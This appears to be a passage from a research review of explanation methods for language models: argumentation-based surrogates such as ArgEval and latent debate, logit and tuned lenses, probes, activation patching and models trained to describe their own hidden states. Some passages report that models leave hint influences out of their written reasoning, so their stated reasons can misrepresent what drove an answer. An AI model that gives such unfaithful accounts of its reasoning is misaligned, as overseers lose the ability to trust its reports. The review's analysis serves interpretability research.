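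The test set had 360 invented patients and nine treatments, with 3,240 labels from rules that an oncologist reviewed. Dejl and colleagues deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with middling results and examined its recommendations for one patient, an 85-year-old with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. This version scored surgery and a long course of radiotherapy at 0.51 each, higher than a more suitable drug.

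For the radiotherapy, Dejl and colleagues changed the scores of six arguments. The four supporters had scores between 0.87 and 0.93, which DF-QuAD combined into 0.9999, and the two attackers, at 0.85 and 0.80, combined into 0.97. The treatment's score was therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03, or about 0.515. The researchers lowered all four supporters to 0.75 and raised the attackers to 0.97 and 0.90. The combined strengths became 0.996 and 0.997, and the treatment's score fell just below 0.5. This looks more like adjusting numbers to get the desired answer than disputing a reason.

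Dejl and colleagues' correction for surgery is more convincing. ArgEval already had the right argument against operating but hadn't applied it to this patient. They edited the description of one patient fact to add that surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour that infiltrates deep structures such as the thalamus, and they clarified the description of a related fact. The score for surgery fell from 0.51 to 0.02.

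After these corrections, the share of scores that matched their labels across all patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent, about 250 more labels. Prompting the same language model directly gave 87.75 percent. The gain is evidence that one correction can carry over to other cases, but the test set made this fairly easy. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus and another third in the brainstem, which the clarified descriptions also mention. The scoring also has a sharp cutoff at 0.5, so a tiny change there can turn a mismatch into a match. A separate measure of how well ArgEval ranked the treatments rose less, from 0.965 to 0.978.

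ArgEval takes little compute to run because the model writes the general arguments only once. Even its version that used the most tokens generated less than half as many as the direct prompting method that used the fewest. However, any flaw in the general arguments affects every patient, and ArgEval's versions matched anywhere from 44 to 88 percent of the labels.

### Training the model to argue

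Argumentative LLMs and ArgEval get their scores from a model that was not trained for the task. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train the scoring model. They also start every claim at a strength of 0.5, so the verdict depends entirely on the arguments. They label a claim True if its final strength is at least 2/3, False if it is at most 1/3, and Uncertain otherwise.

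The training works because DF-QuAD is differentiable, which makes it possible to calculate how a small change in any argument's score would affect the claim's final strength. Each training claim has a known label, which counts as 1 for True, 0 for False and 0.5 for Uncertain. If the arguments about a true claim give it a strength of 0.4, the squared error is 0.36, and training raises the scores of the supporting arguments and lowers those of the attacking ones. Nobody has to label how good each argument is. In a second kind of training, the model that writes the arguments receives a higher reward the closer the final strength is to the range for the correct verdict.

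With Qwen3 8B as the language model, training the scorer raised accuracy from 58.5 to 67.7 percent on 750 claims divided equally among the three verdicts. On 1,746 real-world claims, it raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each verdict, from 40.6 to 46.0 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent on either measure. The best systems that answered directly reached 65.9 percent on the first set, slightly below the argument-based system, and 48.5 percent on the second, slightly above it. Training the model to write better arguments added little, and training both did no better than training the scorer alone.

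The scores that gave the best verdicts on the balanced claims were worse at showing which arguments were good. Freedman and colleagues measured how closely the scores' ranking of arguments matched quality rankings written by GPT-5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The untrained model reached 0.878, but the scorer with 67.7 percent accuracy reached only 0.709. Adding an explicit penalty for bad rankings raised agreement to 0.921, but accuracy on the balanced claims fell to 58.4 percent. Accuracy on the real-world claims stayed about the same.

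### What "faithful by construction" covers

Freedman and colleagues say that inference-time argumentation gives explanations that are faithful by construction. This is correct for the step from scored arguments to verdict, since the DF-QuAD formula uses only those scores. A user can repeat the calculation by hand, and editing a score has exactly the effect the formula predicts. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not guarantee that the written reasons determine the answer.

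But the arguments and scores come from a language model, and the formula doesn't explain why the model scored one argument 0.9 and another 0.7. The prompt for scoring an argument also includes the claim. If the model is already more likely to answer True, it may score the supporting argument higher for that reason, and the graph would then present the model's existing answer as if it were the result of a debate. An experimenter could test for this by adding an irrelevant hint to the prompt and checking whether the scores change while the arguments stay the same.

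These systems also explain a different decision from the one latent debate tries to explain. In the Kepler example, both direct and chain-of-thought prompting gave False, while the argumentative LLM gave True. The argumentative LLM's arguments cannot show why the model answered False, because they belong to a new system that uses the model as a component.

In their first paper, Freedman and colleagues reply that an argument's strength is partly subjective, so human ratings would vary too much to be an ideal standard. They propose judging the scores by whether they lead to correct verdicts. Their later results on ranking show the weakness of this test, since scores can improve the verdicts while describing the individual arguments less well.

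ArgEval offers a more practical answer. The model is given passages from the guidelines when it writes its general arguments, and an expert can compare nine sets of arguments with those passages before the system is used for patients. The expert can correct a bad argument without knowing why the model wrote it, but has to notice that it is bad. Inference-time argumentation has no such source to check against. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that its arguments don't have to rest on retrieved evidence. They leave retrieving evidence and testing whether the explanations help people decide to future work.

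### Judging an argument without its author

Cakar and Kristensson give the most radical reply, that the origin of an argument doesn't matter. They want a check that applies equally to text from people and machines and tests only whether the reasoning is sound. If an AI system argues that a pump will overheat, an engineer can check the premises and the inference. If both are correct, the argument is sound however the model arrived at it.

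To automate such checks, they built a system that turns documents into graphs of arguments. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1-mini extracts the statements, and a smaller trained classifier labels pairs of statements by whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. The user can add a file of known facts, and the system flags any statement that a fact attacks. They demonstrated it on a risk assessment written by a group of AI agents. They picked statements from the document and added facts that contradicted them, and the system found attacks from those facts.

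Planted contradictions are an easier test than the errors agents make on their own. On a standard collection of short argumentative texts, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.79. It found only about 70 percent of the attacks, and when it misses an attack, the user never sees that contradiction. The graph also depends on how both models were trained, so a person who relies on it has to trust two more black boxes.

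The comparison with people is also incomplete, since people are not judged only by their arguments. Courts allow cross-examination, and a patient may want to know whether a drug company paid the doctor who recommends its product, however good the doctor's reasons sound. People also share a similar psychology and can be held responsible for lying, which gives them some grounds for trusting each other that they lack with a language model. Cakar and Kristensson's position is strongest when a claim can be checked independently, because the source's motives and trustworthiness then matter less, but a good argument cannot settle what influenced a decision.

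Dejl and colleagues varied the sex of their invented patients, which normally has no bearing on the choice of treatment for glioblastoma. If a language model recommends a treatment and writes a sensible paragraph in its favour, a reader still cannot rule out that the patient's sex affected the recommendation. In ArgEval, the reader can check whether the conditions of any argument mention sex. If none do, sex can affect the scores only by changing how the language model extracts the other facts, which can be tested by changing "male" to "female" in the description and comparing the results.

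## The case for trained readers and for interventions

Researchers can test a system by changing its input, such as replacing "male" with "female" in a patient's description, and comparing the results. They can also change a model's hidden state and check whether its answer changes. Some hold that readings like latent debate's red and blue cells mean little without this second test. A related objection is that a reader must be fitted to each layer before its output means anything.

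### Where the logit lens goes wrong

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined how predictions change from layer to layer in four open-weight models, the largest being Llama 3 8B. They gave each model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer, and sorted these tokens by how common they are. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text.

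With the logit lens, the top-ranked tokens in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues think the lens fails to decode these states. Picking tokens more or less at random would also nearly always give tokens outside the top thousand. With Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it would do so 99 percent of the time.

Latent debate hides this failure because it compares only two words. Suppose the state at the final colon in layer 5 gives True a score of 1 and False a score of 0, while thousands of unrelated word fragments score higher than either. The softmax over the two words still gives True a probability of 0.73, and the cell gets an initial strength of 0.46. The cell would get the same strength and colour if True and False were the two highest-scoring candidates, with the same gap between them.

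The problem may extend into the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues also gave the models questions with fixed options, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice exam. The valid options reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and the models settled on one of them in the second half. When Pythia 6.9B labeled texts as positive or negative, "positive" ranked higher on average than "negative" at every layer until the last.

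A column of blue cells could therefore reflect a default preference for the word "True" and have nothing to do with Zhangzhou. To check this, one could average each cell's reading over many claims, half of them false, and subtract that average from the cell's reading for a single claim. This would require fitting one number per cell to data, which is a small amount of training.

A result from Chen and colleagues also suggests that the early readings add little. They removed the first 12 layers from latent debate and measured how well the remaining features detected wrong answers on four datasets. Performance rose by 0.1, 1.4 and 2.6 points on three of them and fell by 2.1 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They conclude that the lower layers can provide complementary information, but on average the detector did slightly better without those layers.

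### A correction for each layer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues tries to translate each layer's states into the format of the last layer before applying the logit lens:

`TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)`

Here A_l is a square matrix and b_l a list of offsets, both specific to layer l. Training adjusts them to minimize the KL divergence between the word probabilities at layer l and the model's final ones. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Training needs only ordinary text, without labels, because the target is the model's own output.

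With this correction, the early layers look very different. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80 percent of those early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model starts with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in more of the context.

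But the guesses could come from the lens. If a hidden state contained no information about the next word, training could at best set the offsets so that the lens always outputs the average word frequencies. The top-ranked token would then be something like "the", whatever the model was doing. Gupta and colleagues argue that such a bias would appear in every layer, since all the layers' corrections have the same training goal. This argument is unconvincing because a lens needs to fall back on word frequencies only where the states contain little information about the next word, which is most likely in the early layers.

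Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a new tuned lens in which the word "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight. In their example from Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the lens created the pattern, although the test covered only one word.

### Does the plain lens do well enough?

Li and colleagues, who used the logit lens to study written reasoning, viewed the lens more favourably. They compared it with a tuned lens and with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and has the same model put the state's content into words. Like the logit lens, Patchscopes fits no parameters.

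Across 8,864 reasoning steps from three models, the logit lens and Patchscopes agreed about three-quarters of the time on whether a state contained the correct answer. Whenever they disagreed in the middle layers, only Patchscopes found the answer, so Li and colleagues call the logit lens conservative.

However, a lens that never found the answer would have scored just as well. Patchscopes alone found it on 24.4 percent of steps. A method that always reported "no answer yet" would agree with Patchscopes wherever Patchscopes found nothing, and would never raise a false alarm. The logit lens may have been close to this in the middle layers. In most of the settings Li and colleagues examined for Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80 percent of the rise in the correct answer's probability happened in the last 13 percent of the layers, about four of 32.

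The same doubt applies to the lens's near-perfect agreement with a tuned lens, because two lenses would also agree if neither detected anything. The tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples, which is very few for a correction with millions of parameters per layer.

These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues. Li and colleagues compared the methods at middle and final layers, while the clearest failures occur in early ones. They also used the lens for an easier task, detecting when the probability of one answer passes 0.3. Latent debate depends on which of two words scores higher, even when the difference is small, so a slight distortion can reverse their order.

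At the final layer, agreement with Patchscopes was no better, at 74.7 percent. The logit lens can't be wrong about the next word there, because it is the model's own output step. Patchscopes probably found information about the answer that the model was not about to output, or else the model computed the answer while decoding the state. The agreement rates don't show which explanation is right.

### Probes

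A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read one particular thing from hidden states. A researcher might collect Llama's hidden states for several hundred claims, label each of its verdicts as right or wrong, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can use information in any format, because training determines how the classifier uses each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state.

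Chen and colleagues tested an existing probe called SAPLMA, which applies a small neural network to the states of a single layer. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Averaged over three sets of claims, SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.80 for each of four layers. The states of a single layer therefore contain a good deal of information about whether the model is wrong, even when they aren't translated into votes for True or False.

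A probe can also learn patterns in wrong answers that are specific to one dataset. SAPLMA scored 0.72 on TruthfulQA when trained on examples of the same kind. When Chen and colleagues trained it on common-sense claims and tested it on TruthfulQA, it scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

A probe's accuracy also depends on its design. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained probes scored 88 percent on a benchmark with one architecture and 32 percent on the same benchmark with another. So a probe may fail just because it is the wrong kind. If a probe succeeds, it shows that information about the answer is present, but the model may never use that information.

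### Swapping hidden states

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a state. It starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", which the model should complete with "France" and "Italy".

The experimenter first runs the Rome prompt and saves the hidden state at "Rome" from some layer l. The next step is to run the Paris prompt, replace the state at "Paris" in the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. If x is the Paris prompt, x' the Rome prompt and t the position of the city's name, the patched run is

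`M(x; h_(l,t)(x) ← h_(l,t)(x'))`

If the model now answers Italy, the swapped state carried the information that decided the answer. If it still answers France, the later layers did not depend on that state, perhaps because attention had already copied the information to a later position.

For the Zhangzhou claim, the second prompt could replace "China" with "Japan", which should change the verdict to False. Swapping each of the 186 states in the graph separately would show which ones can change the verdict. These may not be the most strongly coloured ones. In a middle layer, the state at "China" might record which country the claim names, without yet favouring True or False. The logit lens would then show a weak or arbitrary lean, even though the verdict depends on that state.

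Patching takes far more compute than reading. It would need up to 186 more runs for this one claim, or up to 93,000 for a dataset of 500 claims. Someone also has to find a suitable second prompt for each claim. Chen and colleagues mention interventions only as future work, as a way to steer a model away from wrong answers.

Gupta and colleagues used patching to check what their tuned lens had shown. They saved Pythia 6.9B's state at the answer position while it judged whether a text was positive or negative, then inserted that state into the same layer while the model answered an exam question. When they swapped the state in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they swapped it in a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

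This is good evidence that the model first finds the valid options and then chooses among them, because the experiment doesn't rely on any lens. The tuned lens put the transition between the two phases in about the right place for three of the four models. It put the transition too late for Llama 3 8B, which of the four is the most closely related to the model in Chen and colleagues' Zhangzhou example. This was partly because "neutral" ranked among the top words even though it wasn't an option.

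Interventions can mislead too. To remove the direction of the correct answer from hidden states, Li and colleagues subtracted the state's component along that direction up to ten times, although once is enough to remove it. Subtracting it ten times leaves a component nine times as large as the original, pointing the opposite way. In some runs the model then produced only repeated fragments of a nonsense word from the answer. A model producing such output will get the question wrong whether or not the removed component was something like a belief.

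Their figure of 55 percent for changed answers was also unusually high. The four models they tested each averaged between 12 and 17 percent.

### Models that describe their own states

Li, Guo and colleagues combined the two approaches by training language models to describe hidden states and to predict the results of interventions. They took the correct descriptions and results from existing interpretability tools. They mainly asked whether a model can describe itself better than another model can describe it. A model is not strictly the same after training, so they kept the original unchanged and trained a copy to explain it.

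In one set of experiments, the explaining model had a direction from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B inserted into it and had to describe the kind of text that activates that direction. If a direction was active at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names". The explaining models were trained on directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into simpler parts. They were then tested on new directions of this kind and on complete hidden states.

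A language model scored the descriptions of the new directions by comparing them with existing labels. Complete hidden states had no such labels, so another model used each description to predict which words in a text would match the state most closely. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual values. The table gives both scores on a scale up to 100.

| Explaining model | New directions | Complete hidden states |
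|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70 | 21 |
| Label of the most similar training example | 59 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40 | 43 |

Training nearly doubled Llama's score on the kind of direction it was trained on, but helped much less on complete hidden states, which are what latent debate reads. On those states, the untrained Llama did better than both a trained model from another family and a trained model almost nine times its size. So a model seems to have an advantage in reading its own states, and some of that advantage needs no training. However, the untrained score is somewhat inflated because it counts only the best of five attempts.

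In a further experiment, Qwen3 8B learned to predict whether activation patching on itself would change its output and, if so, to what. After training, it got both parts right 64 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54 percent after the same training, which suggests that a model can learn much of this skill without being the one whose output it predicts. In these experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues averaged the states over a block of layers and swapped the whole block, which is less precise than swapping a single cell of latent debate's grid.

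The contrast was larger when the explaining model had to judge whether a hint had influenced an answer. The researchers added lines such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and asked the model what would happen without the hint. The trained Qwen was right 83 percent of the time and Llama 58 percent. Before training, Qwen predicted that the answer would change only 8.6 percent of the time, although removing the hint changed it in about half of the cases. Omitting such influences makes a model's ordinary written reasoning hard to trust.

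Li, Guo and colleagues warn that people must check such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Their training data is imperfect. In one test, the trained Llama's descriptions scored higher than the labels they had used as the correct answers. Errors can also be harder to notice in a fluent description than in a coloured cell, since readers may find the description persuasive before anyone has checked it.

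### The tuned lens inside latent debate

Chen and colleagues compared the two lenses by using each as the interpreter in latent debate. On three datasets, the tuned lens raised the surrogate's average agreement with the model from 86.6 to 93.2 percent. But the average AUROC of the hallucination detector that uses the same graphs fell from 0.865 to 0.670.

Agreement rose overall but fell from 89.2 to 83.4 percent on claims about companies, so agreement on the other two datasets must have averaged about 98 percent.

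Chen and colleagues didn't test why the two scores moved in opposite directions, but the training goal of the tuned lens suggests a reason. Its corrections are trained to make each layer's reading as close as possible to the final output. If the model is going to answer True, training pushes the earlier readings towards True as well. The surrogate then agrees with the model more often, but the detector has less internal disagreement to use. In the extreme case, every cell would have the colour of the model's answer, so agreement would be perfect but the graph would add no information beyond the answer.

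One test would be to count the attack arrows that each lens produces for the same claims. If this explanation is right, the tuned lens should produce fewer, and the reduction should be largest for claims that the model gets wrong. A second test would be to apply only part of the correction, for example by moving each state a quarter, half or three quarters of the way to its corrected version. As the correction increases, agreement should gradually rise and detection should gradually get worse. One could also train a lens for a goal other than predicting the final output and see whether detection recovers.

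Before any of this, someone should repeat the comparison with a single model. Chen and colleagues name Llama 3 8B Instruct as the model for this experiment, but their logit lens results are identical to those they report for Llama 3.1 8B. If the two lenses were applied to different models, the models would also have made different mistakes, which could explain some or all of the drop in AUROC.

Even if the explanation holds, it doesn't show that the logit lens reads the model's states correctly. The lens might make more errors on unfamiliar claims, which the model is also more likely to get wrong. The apparent disagreement would then help detect wrong answers even if the model contained nothing like a debate. The tuned lens's higher agreement with the final output doesn't prove that it reads the states better either, because it is trained to produce that agreement.

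### What training costs

A tuned lens for the 31 layers that latent debate reads in Llama 3.1 8B has about 520 million values to fit, equal to 6.5 percent of the model's weights, but it can be trained on any ordinary text. Probes are much smaller but need labelled answers. Self-describing models require training a large model on descriptions. Li, Guo and colleagues found that 1,024 examples per layer, less than 1 percent of what was available, were enough for Llama to reach 89 percent of its final score on complete hidden states. Across all the layers, that is still more than 30,000 descriptions that another tool has to produce first.

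A reader usually has to be retrained for each new model, because different models can represent the same meaning with different numbers in their hidden states. Closely related models are an exception. Llama 3 8B learned to describe the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did, while Qwen3 8B did far worse. Anyone studying a newly released model therefore has to wait for a suitable reader or train one, whereas the logit lens works as soon as the weights are public.

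The most serious drawback is that a reader may add content of its own. Suppose a reader receives the Zhangzhou claim along with a hidden state and outputs "the model knows that Zhangzhou is in China". A language model that has learned some geography could produce this sentence from the claim alone. To check, an experimenter could give the reader the same claim with a hidden state from an unrelated prompt. If the output stays the same, it doesn't come from the hidden state.

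Training-free methods can have the same problem. Patchscopes uses an entire language model to decode a single state, so it may also supply an answer that the state doesn't contain. The logit lens is less likely to do this because it only multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, which can misread the state but can't retrieve a fact such as Zhangzhou's location.

### How training-free is latent debate?

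Latent debate fits no parameters to the model it explains, but its token weights come from a trained cross-encoder, a version of the RoBERTa language model. The cross-encoder's scores have no particular connection to how Llama processes a claim. A word can matter to a sentence's meaning while the hidden states at that word have little effect on the verdict, and the reverse is also possible.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version without these weights. Average agreement over seven datasets fell from 85.9 to 82.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 93.5 to 92.1 percent for Mistral 7B, and from 97.1 to 95.6 percent for Llama 2 13B. The method can therefore work without an outside model, with a modest drop in average agreement. The drop was much larger in some cases, such as on a set of counterfactual statements, where Llama 3.1 8B's agreement fell from 78.2 to 68.2 percent.

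Researchers can also fit a method to data without training anything. If they try several ways to connect the arguments and keep the one that agrees best with the model, they have used the data to choose a design, though this is far less flexible than adjusting 520 million values. To detect wrong answers, Chen and colleagues train a classifier on features of the graphs, using half of each dataset, so the training-free label applies to the surrogate and its drawings but not to the detector.

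The first version of their paper described the method as "Training-Free and Fast", and the revision dropped "fast". Most of the computation goes into the token weights. RoBERTa-large performs roughly 300 million multiplications per token. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a graph over six of those tokens, the cross-encoder's comparisons would take about 70 billion multiplications, nearly half of the 160 billion that Llama 3.1 8B uses to process the prompt.

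## Does matching the model's answers show how it reached them?

The main evidence that latent debate imitates a language model is its consistency score, the share of claims on which the graph and the model give the same verdict. Chen and colleagues measured this on six datasets of 500 claims, with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. Three datasets contain ready-made claims, which are common-sense statements, statements about companies, and counterfactual claims such as "Apple A5 was created by Google". The researchers made the other three by joining open questions from TriviaQA, MuSiQue and TruthfulQA to right or wrong answers. Half the claims in each dataset are true.

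They compared the graph with simpler ways of using the same logit lens readings. One method averages all the readings and takes the sign of the result, and another takes a majority vote. They also tested the graph without its token weights, and a single reading, taken from the top right corner of the grid. That reading comes from the final colon of the prompt in the highest layer the graph uses. These are the average scores, in percent:

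| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent debate | 83.6 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| Average or majority vote, whichever scored higher | 80.0 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| Latent debate without token weights | 80.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| Top right reading alone | 87.0 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

Latent debate beat the average and the vote by 3.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 6.6 points on Llama 2 13B, and 1.7 points on Mistral, or 50 claims out of 3,000. The first version of the paper also included a seventh dataset, about cities, which slightly raised the graph's averages.

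Chen and colleagues later added two Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. On three of the datasets, the graph agreed with the smaller model on 91.9 percent of claims and with the larger on 91.0 percent. The researchers give no scores for simpler methods on the Qwen models, so it is hard to tell how much of that agreement is due to the graph.

### The score for always answering True

On MuSiQue with Llama 3.1 8B, five of the six methods in the main comparison scored exactly 77.0 percent: the average, the vote, latent debate and two of its variants. The sixth, which picks one reading at random, scored differently.

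Five different calculations are unlikely to match the model on exactly 385 of 500 claims by coincidence. A simpler explanation is that all five gave one answer, probably True, to all 500 claims, and that Llama gave that answer 385 times. If so, a program that printed "True" for every claim without using the model would also have scored 77.0 percent.

Other datasets show a similar pattern for this model. On TruthfulQA, four methods scored 90.2 percent and latent debate scored 90.6. On TriviaQA, all five methods scored between 73.0 and 74.0. Chen and colleagues don't report the score for always giving the same answer, although they could calculate it just by counting how often each model said True.

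If the simple average amounted to a constant answer on all six datasets, a constant answer would agree with Llama 3.1 8B about 80 percent of the time, leaving about 20 percentage points for a better method to gain. Latent debate gained 3.6 points, and the top right reading gained 7.

It would also mean that Llama 3.1 8B was poor at this task. If half the claims are true, a model that gives the same answer to 90 percent of the claims can be right about at most 60 percent. A surrogate could match such a model 90 percent of the time by always giving that answer, regardless of the claim.

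The cities dataset from the first version is better evidence for latent debate. Half of its claims were true and Llama 3.1 8B got only 1 percent of them wrong, so a constant answer would have matched the model about half the time. The simple average did no better, at 49.0 percent. The vote scored 90.8 percent and latent debate scored 100 percent, so on these claims, at least, the graph's verdict followed the model's.

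The constant-answer problem is probably smaller for Llama 2 13B. On MuSiQue, for instance, its scores ranged from 84.4 percent for the simple average to 93.6 percent for latent debate, so the methods must have answered many claims differently.

### One reading against 186

The top right reading alone matched the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral more often than the whole graph did. Across all 18 pairs of model and dataset, the single reading scored higher in 11, the graph in 6, and they tied in one. The graph did best on Llama 2 13B, where it scored higher than the single reading on five of six datasets. Its worst result was on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 74.0 percent and the single reading scored 88.2 percent.

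It makes sense that this reading does well, because the model predicts its verdict from the state at the final colon, and only one more layer can change that state. Reading the last layer itself would give perfect agreement, because the reading would then be the model's answer. The basic weakness of fidelity as a measure is that the easiest way to raise it is to read closer to the output, where there is less left to explain.

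The graph includes the top right reading, so the graph must sometimes overrule that reading. This can happen easily under the update rule. Suppose the top right argument has an initial strength of −1, the firmest possible False, and a token weight of 1. Two arguments feed into it, each with a strength of up to 1. If their strengths add up to more than about 0.55, the top right argument ends up positive and the graph answers True. With a token weight of 0.1, a total of about 0.09 is enough.

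A weak preference for True can build up to such a total over many layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every layer the argument to the left of the rightmost one ends at 0.3, while the rightmost states lean neither way. The rightmost argument then has a final strength of 0.29 in the first layer, 0.53 in the second and 0.68 in the third, and it soon settles near 0.80. At the top, the incoming total is 1.10. Even if the last argument has an initial strength of −1 with full token weight, it ends at 0.60, so the verdict doesn't change. The graph could therefore turn a default lean into a constant answer while the model's last states still distinguish true claims from false ones.

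Without the token weights, the graph matches Llama 3.1 8B's answers practically no better than a vote does, so the weights account for almost all of its lead over the simple methods. A component can therefore improve the match with Llama's answers without containing any information about how Llama works.

Chen and colleagues reply that a single argument is not an ideal baseline. They want a structured surrogate, and they say a single reading copies only the model's answers and is much less useful for detecting wrong ones.

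Chen and colleagues' reply is reasonable as a statement of their goal, but it doesn't fit their choice of comparisons. Their list of structured surrogates includes the method that picks one reading at random and uses it as the verdict. If one random reading counts as a structured surrogate, it is hard to see why one well-chosen reading doesn't. The reply also means that the case for latent debate has to rest on its structure, which the consistency score doesn't measure. In their discussion of limitations, they concede that latent debate has no significant advantage in fidelity over simpler methods.

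### The graph's arrows and the model's connections

Chen and colleagues write the goal of a structured surrogate as

`S(x) = (ĥ(x), ŷ(x))`, with `ĥ(x) ≈ h(x)` and `ŷ(x) ≈ y(x)`

where y is the model's answer, h is its internal structure, and the hats mark the surrogate's versions. The consistency score measures how closely ŷ matches y. They report no measure of how closely ĥ matches h.

The graph takes its initial strengths from the model's own hidden states, which arguably makes ĥ resemble h automatically. But the simple average and the vote use the same readings. Latent debate adds a set of arrows and a rule for following them, so the arrows and the rule need to resemble the model.

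In a transformer, the design behind these language models, the state at a token in layer 12 depends on the layer 11 states at that token and all earlier ones. It doesn't depend on other states in layer 12, because the model computes all the states in a layer in parallel. With six tokens and 31 layers, there are 21 direct connections between each pair of neighbouring layers (6 from a token to itself and 15 from earlier tokens to later ones), or 630 in total.

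A latent debate graph of the same size has 185 arrows. Thirty of them run up the rightmost column and correspond to real connections. The other 155 run from left to right within a layer, where the model has no direct connections. For example, changing Llama's layer 12 state at "statement" would not change the layer 12 state at the next word, although the graph has an arrow between them.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures the overlap between two circuits, parts of a network that can each do a task alone, by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. By this measure, the graph and the six-token section of the model overlap by about 4 percent, sharing 30 connections out of 785. The measure is crude because it counts a connection that carries almost nothing the same as one that determines the answer. The arrows within a layer could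 also be read as attention, which does move information from left to right, though it arrives one layer later. Even then, each word in the graph receives information only from its immediate neighbour, whereas attention can draw on any earlier word.

Making the graph more like the model lowered its score. In a separate comparison of layouts, the original design averaged 84.3 percent, while a layout that links each token to itself in the next layer, as a transformer does, averaged 58.6 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent. In the main comparison, the denser version also scored below the original, averaging about 79, 85 and 80 percent on the three models.

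The realistic layout probably does badly because hidden states are running totals. A token's logit lens reading in layer 12 already includes most of its layer 11 reading, so an arrow from one to the other counts the same evidence twice. Over 31 layers, a misleading early reading can count many times. The original layout repeats evidence like this only in the rightmost column. A follow-up test could avoid the repetition by using what each layer adds as the argument, instead of the running total, and check whether the realistic layout still does badly.

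Researchers close to Chen and colleagues have tried to assess structure before. Albini and colleagues reported that their argumentative explanations of neural networks had "deep-fidelity", meaning they matched a network's inner workings as well as its output. Latent debate had a similar goal, and a comparable measurement would be better evidence of whether it succeeded than matched answers on another dataset.

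### Is a matching surrogate an explanation?

Rudin (2018) raises a well-known objection to all surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She writes that "Explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate agrees with a model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and people who can't tell which ones have no good reason to trust any of them.

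By this count, for about one in six of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, latent debate explains a verdict the model didn't give. These cases do little harm because the user can see both verdicts and ignore the graph when they differ.

Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can match nearly every answer and still use different information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could predict the scores of a program that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond such correlations.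 She proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Latent debate has better evidence than ProPublica had, because it reads the model's internal states instead of relying only on inputs and outputs. However, the same confusion can arise inside the model. A state in layer 20 may lean towards True whenever the model answers True because it is correlated with another state that determines the answer. The graph would show it as a blue cell that supports the verdict, even if replacing it would not change the answer.

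An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the parts of an image that a classifier relied on. One is meant to explain why the image might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, but they look almost the same. Latent debate could be checked similarly by drawing grids for many unrelated claims and asking readers to match each grid to its claim. Most of the columns stand for the same instruction words in every grid, so the grids might look much alike.

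Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly. She points to a model with three rules about age and past crimes that predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. She had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a black box. Her strongest evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features such as age, and she wrote before language models came into wide use. Nobody has a short list of rules that can judge arbitrary sentences. For language models, her argument is therefore a better reason to be modest about what a surrogate explains than to do without the model.

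Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends simple surrogates by holding them to a lower standard. He compares them to toy models in science, such as Boyle's law, which people find useful even though it highly idealises gases. One of his examples is a small decision tree that other researchers extracted from an opaque program that predicts diabetes. Patients can see from the tree that lowering their cholesterol and smoking less would together reduce their predicted risk. In a user test, participants answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

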